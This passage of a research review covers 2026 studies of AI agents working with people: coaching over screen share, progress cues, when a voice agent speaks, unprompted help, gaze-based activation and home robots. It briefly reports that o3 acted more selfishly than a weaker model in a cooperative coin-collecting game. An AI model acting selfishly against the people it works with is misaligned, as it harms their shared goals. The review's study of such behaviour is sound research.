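A model that scores low may still be able to cooperate. In a coin-collecting game with partly conflicting interests, o3 was good at collecting coins but acted more selfishly than the weaker InternVL3-78B, and instructions to cooperate changed its behaviour. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

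### Working beside a person

An agent that watches someone's screen sees nearly what she sees, but may make little use of it. For *DigitalCoach* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026), human experts taught novices to use programs such as Excel and Blender over a video call. The researchers then had six models write the coach's next remark, and scored from 1 to 100 how closely it matched the human coach's. GPT-5.4 scored 32.4 with both the conversation and the screen, 31.8 with only the conversation, and 25.3 with only the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher without the screen (35.9) than with it (32.3).

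This doesn't prove that the models couldn't read the screen, since a learner often says what she is looking at. But in live sessions, learners with model coaches reached fewer milestones and retained fewer skills, and the models struggled to keep up with changes on the screen. Giving the models an accurate written description of the screen, as Xu and colleagues did with their games, would help show whether they misread the screen or read it correctly but ignored it.

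When an agent uses a computer for someone, that person has to keep track of what it is doing. In *Sidekick* (2026), 30 people did other work while an agent did this for them. They multitasked significantly better when the agent signalled its progress with ambient cues and summarised its actions in more than text. Better communication can therefore make an agent easier to work with even if it gets no better at using a computer.

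A voice agent also has to know when to speak. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) compares the help a blind woman got from a person on a video call and from a voice agent that received video as she searched a blanket for a stain. The person could speak up on seeing something useful. The agent couldn't start an action in response to the video, so it would stay silent if the stain came into view between two questions. The study describes a single participant, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

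Records of human helpers suggest that offering help unasked matters. Ajikumar, Qorbani and colleagues (2026), in *DYAD*, recorded a trained helper assisting people who were assembling gearboxes. The assemblers asked for help 611 times, and the helper gave assistance 851 times. Some requests probably needed several responses, but the helper may also have given a good deal of help without being asked. An agent that offered help this way would have to judge when an interruption was worthwhile.

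An assistant in a shared conversation also has to detect when someone is talking to it. In *Beyond Activation* (2026), people planned a trip with a researcher and looked at a virtual assistant to address it. Of 500 recorded events, 496 were deliberate attempts to speak to the assistant. This suggests that people seldom activated the assistant by accident when they looked at it, but it doesn't show how well the assistant answered.

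There is little evidence about how well current models work with people in real homes. *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot that helps people find objects through speech and physical actions, and reported high usability and effective task completion. But a robot can be easy to use and still slow people down, as the PARTNR models did. To find out whether current models do too, someone would have to repeat the PARTNR comparison in real kitchens, timing people working alone, with another person, and with a robot that runs a current model.
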